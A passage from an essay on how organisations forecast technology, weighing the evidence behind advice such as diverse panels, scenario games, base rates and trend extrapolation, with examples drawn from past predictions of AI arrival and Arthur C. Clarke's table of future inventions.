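Organisations that run technology forecasts have received plenty of advice with less evidence behind it. The United States National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) attributes many surprises to ignorance, and distinguishes people who know they are missing something from people who don't. It recommends recruiting participants of many ages, cultures and professions, letting them answer in their own languages, and having both insiders and outsiders audit the process regularly. For a 20-year forecast in medicine, for example, it suggests asking researchers in their thirties, who by then will be at the age when pioneers in the field usually make their mark. It also recommends that forecasters use scenarios and games to "imagine the unimaginable".

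The chapter that makes these recommendations reports no trial of them, but it does cite a study in which Chinese participants in Hong Kong responded differently depending on whether the instructions were in Mandarin, Cantonese or English. This is a good reason to worry about who is asking the questions, but it doesn't show that a multilingual panel forecasts better.

Some of the advice has indirect support, since pooling forecasts improved accuracy in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. People with different backgrounds may also picture different routes, although pooling their answers won't help if they have all missed the same one. The scenarios and games are riskier. They could reveal an overlooked route, but working through scenarios also inflated the probabilities given by Tetlock's experts. A panel could reduce this risk by using games only to collect possibilities,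 then having people who did not play estimate the probabilities, with those for competing outcomes adding up to 100%. This is my own suggestion, and like the Council's advice, it needs testing.

Bonaccorsi and colleagues' 2020 paper, written for people who run foresight exercises, covers anchoring, overconfidence and the planning fallacy, among other biases. Functional reasoning, which some of the same researchers had discussed a year earlier, is a sensible way to find routes that nobody has pictured. But their experts had struggled to keep using it, so instructing a panel to do so may not be enough. Organisers could test this by randomly assigning panels to start from either a need or a device, then scoring both sets of forecasts later.

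### Base rates and trends

A forecaster who doubts a scenario can check it against the past, which does not require imagining the future. This remedy has been tested more than most. In Buehler and colleagues' study, it stopped students' predictions from being too early on average, and in the 2022 tournament, extending the current trend worked at least as well as individual judgement.

Gwern suggests extrapolating a trend for 20 years and asking whether it has already continued through a change of method, as the growth of computing did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Such a trend is less likely to end when one method reaches its limit. Rayhawk and colleagues were more sceptical, and warned that trends in AI could easily break because conditions differ from those the data came from. A trend also has to measure what a project lacks most, which Markram's trend in computing power did not.

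Past predictions can provide a base rate too. *How We're Predicting AI* analyses 95 forecasts of when AI would arrive, and finds that expert forecasts contradicted one another and resembled both non-expert forecasts and forecasts that had already failed. It also finds some support for the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. If people name roughly the same distance whatever the state of the field, we learn little about AI from a forecast of "about 20 years" unless the forecaster can say what has changed.

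A base rate can reintroduce the availability heuristic, however, if the forecaster uses whichever cases come to mind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders examined walking robots, the simulated worm, self-driving cars and the reading of medical scans. They describe these as tasks AI had not yet solved, so the cases could hardly have suggested fast progress. They mention successes such as Go and protein folding, but as a preface to the unsolved tasks. A forecaster who based the rate on the successes might have reached a much higher figure by the same method.

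One way to avoid this is to choose the cases before looking at how they turned out, for instance by taking every prediction in an old book. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly do this in a footnote on the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who published a table of future inventions and warned readers not to take it too seriously. They name ten that still did not exist by 2020, including fusion power, weather control and colonies on other planets. They also list three that Clarke got more or less right, such as personal radios and translating machines, and perhaps a fourth, efficient storage of electricity. Two of the four were well behind schedule. That is a success rate of at most 4 in 14, or 29%, and it covers only inventions that one unusually imaginative person could picture.
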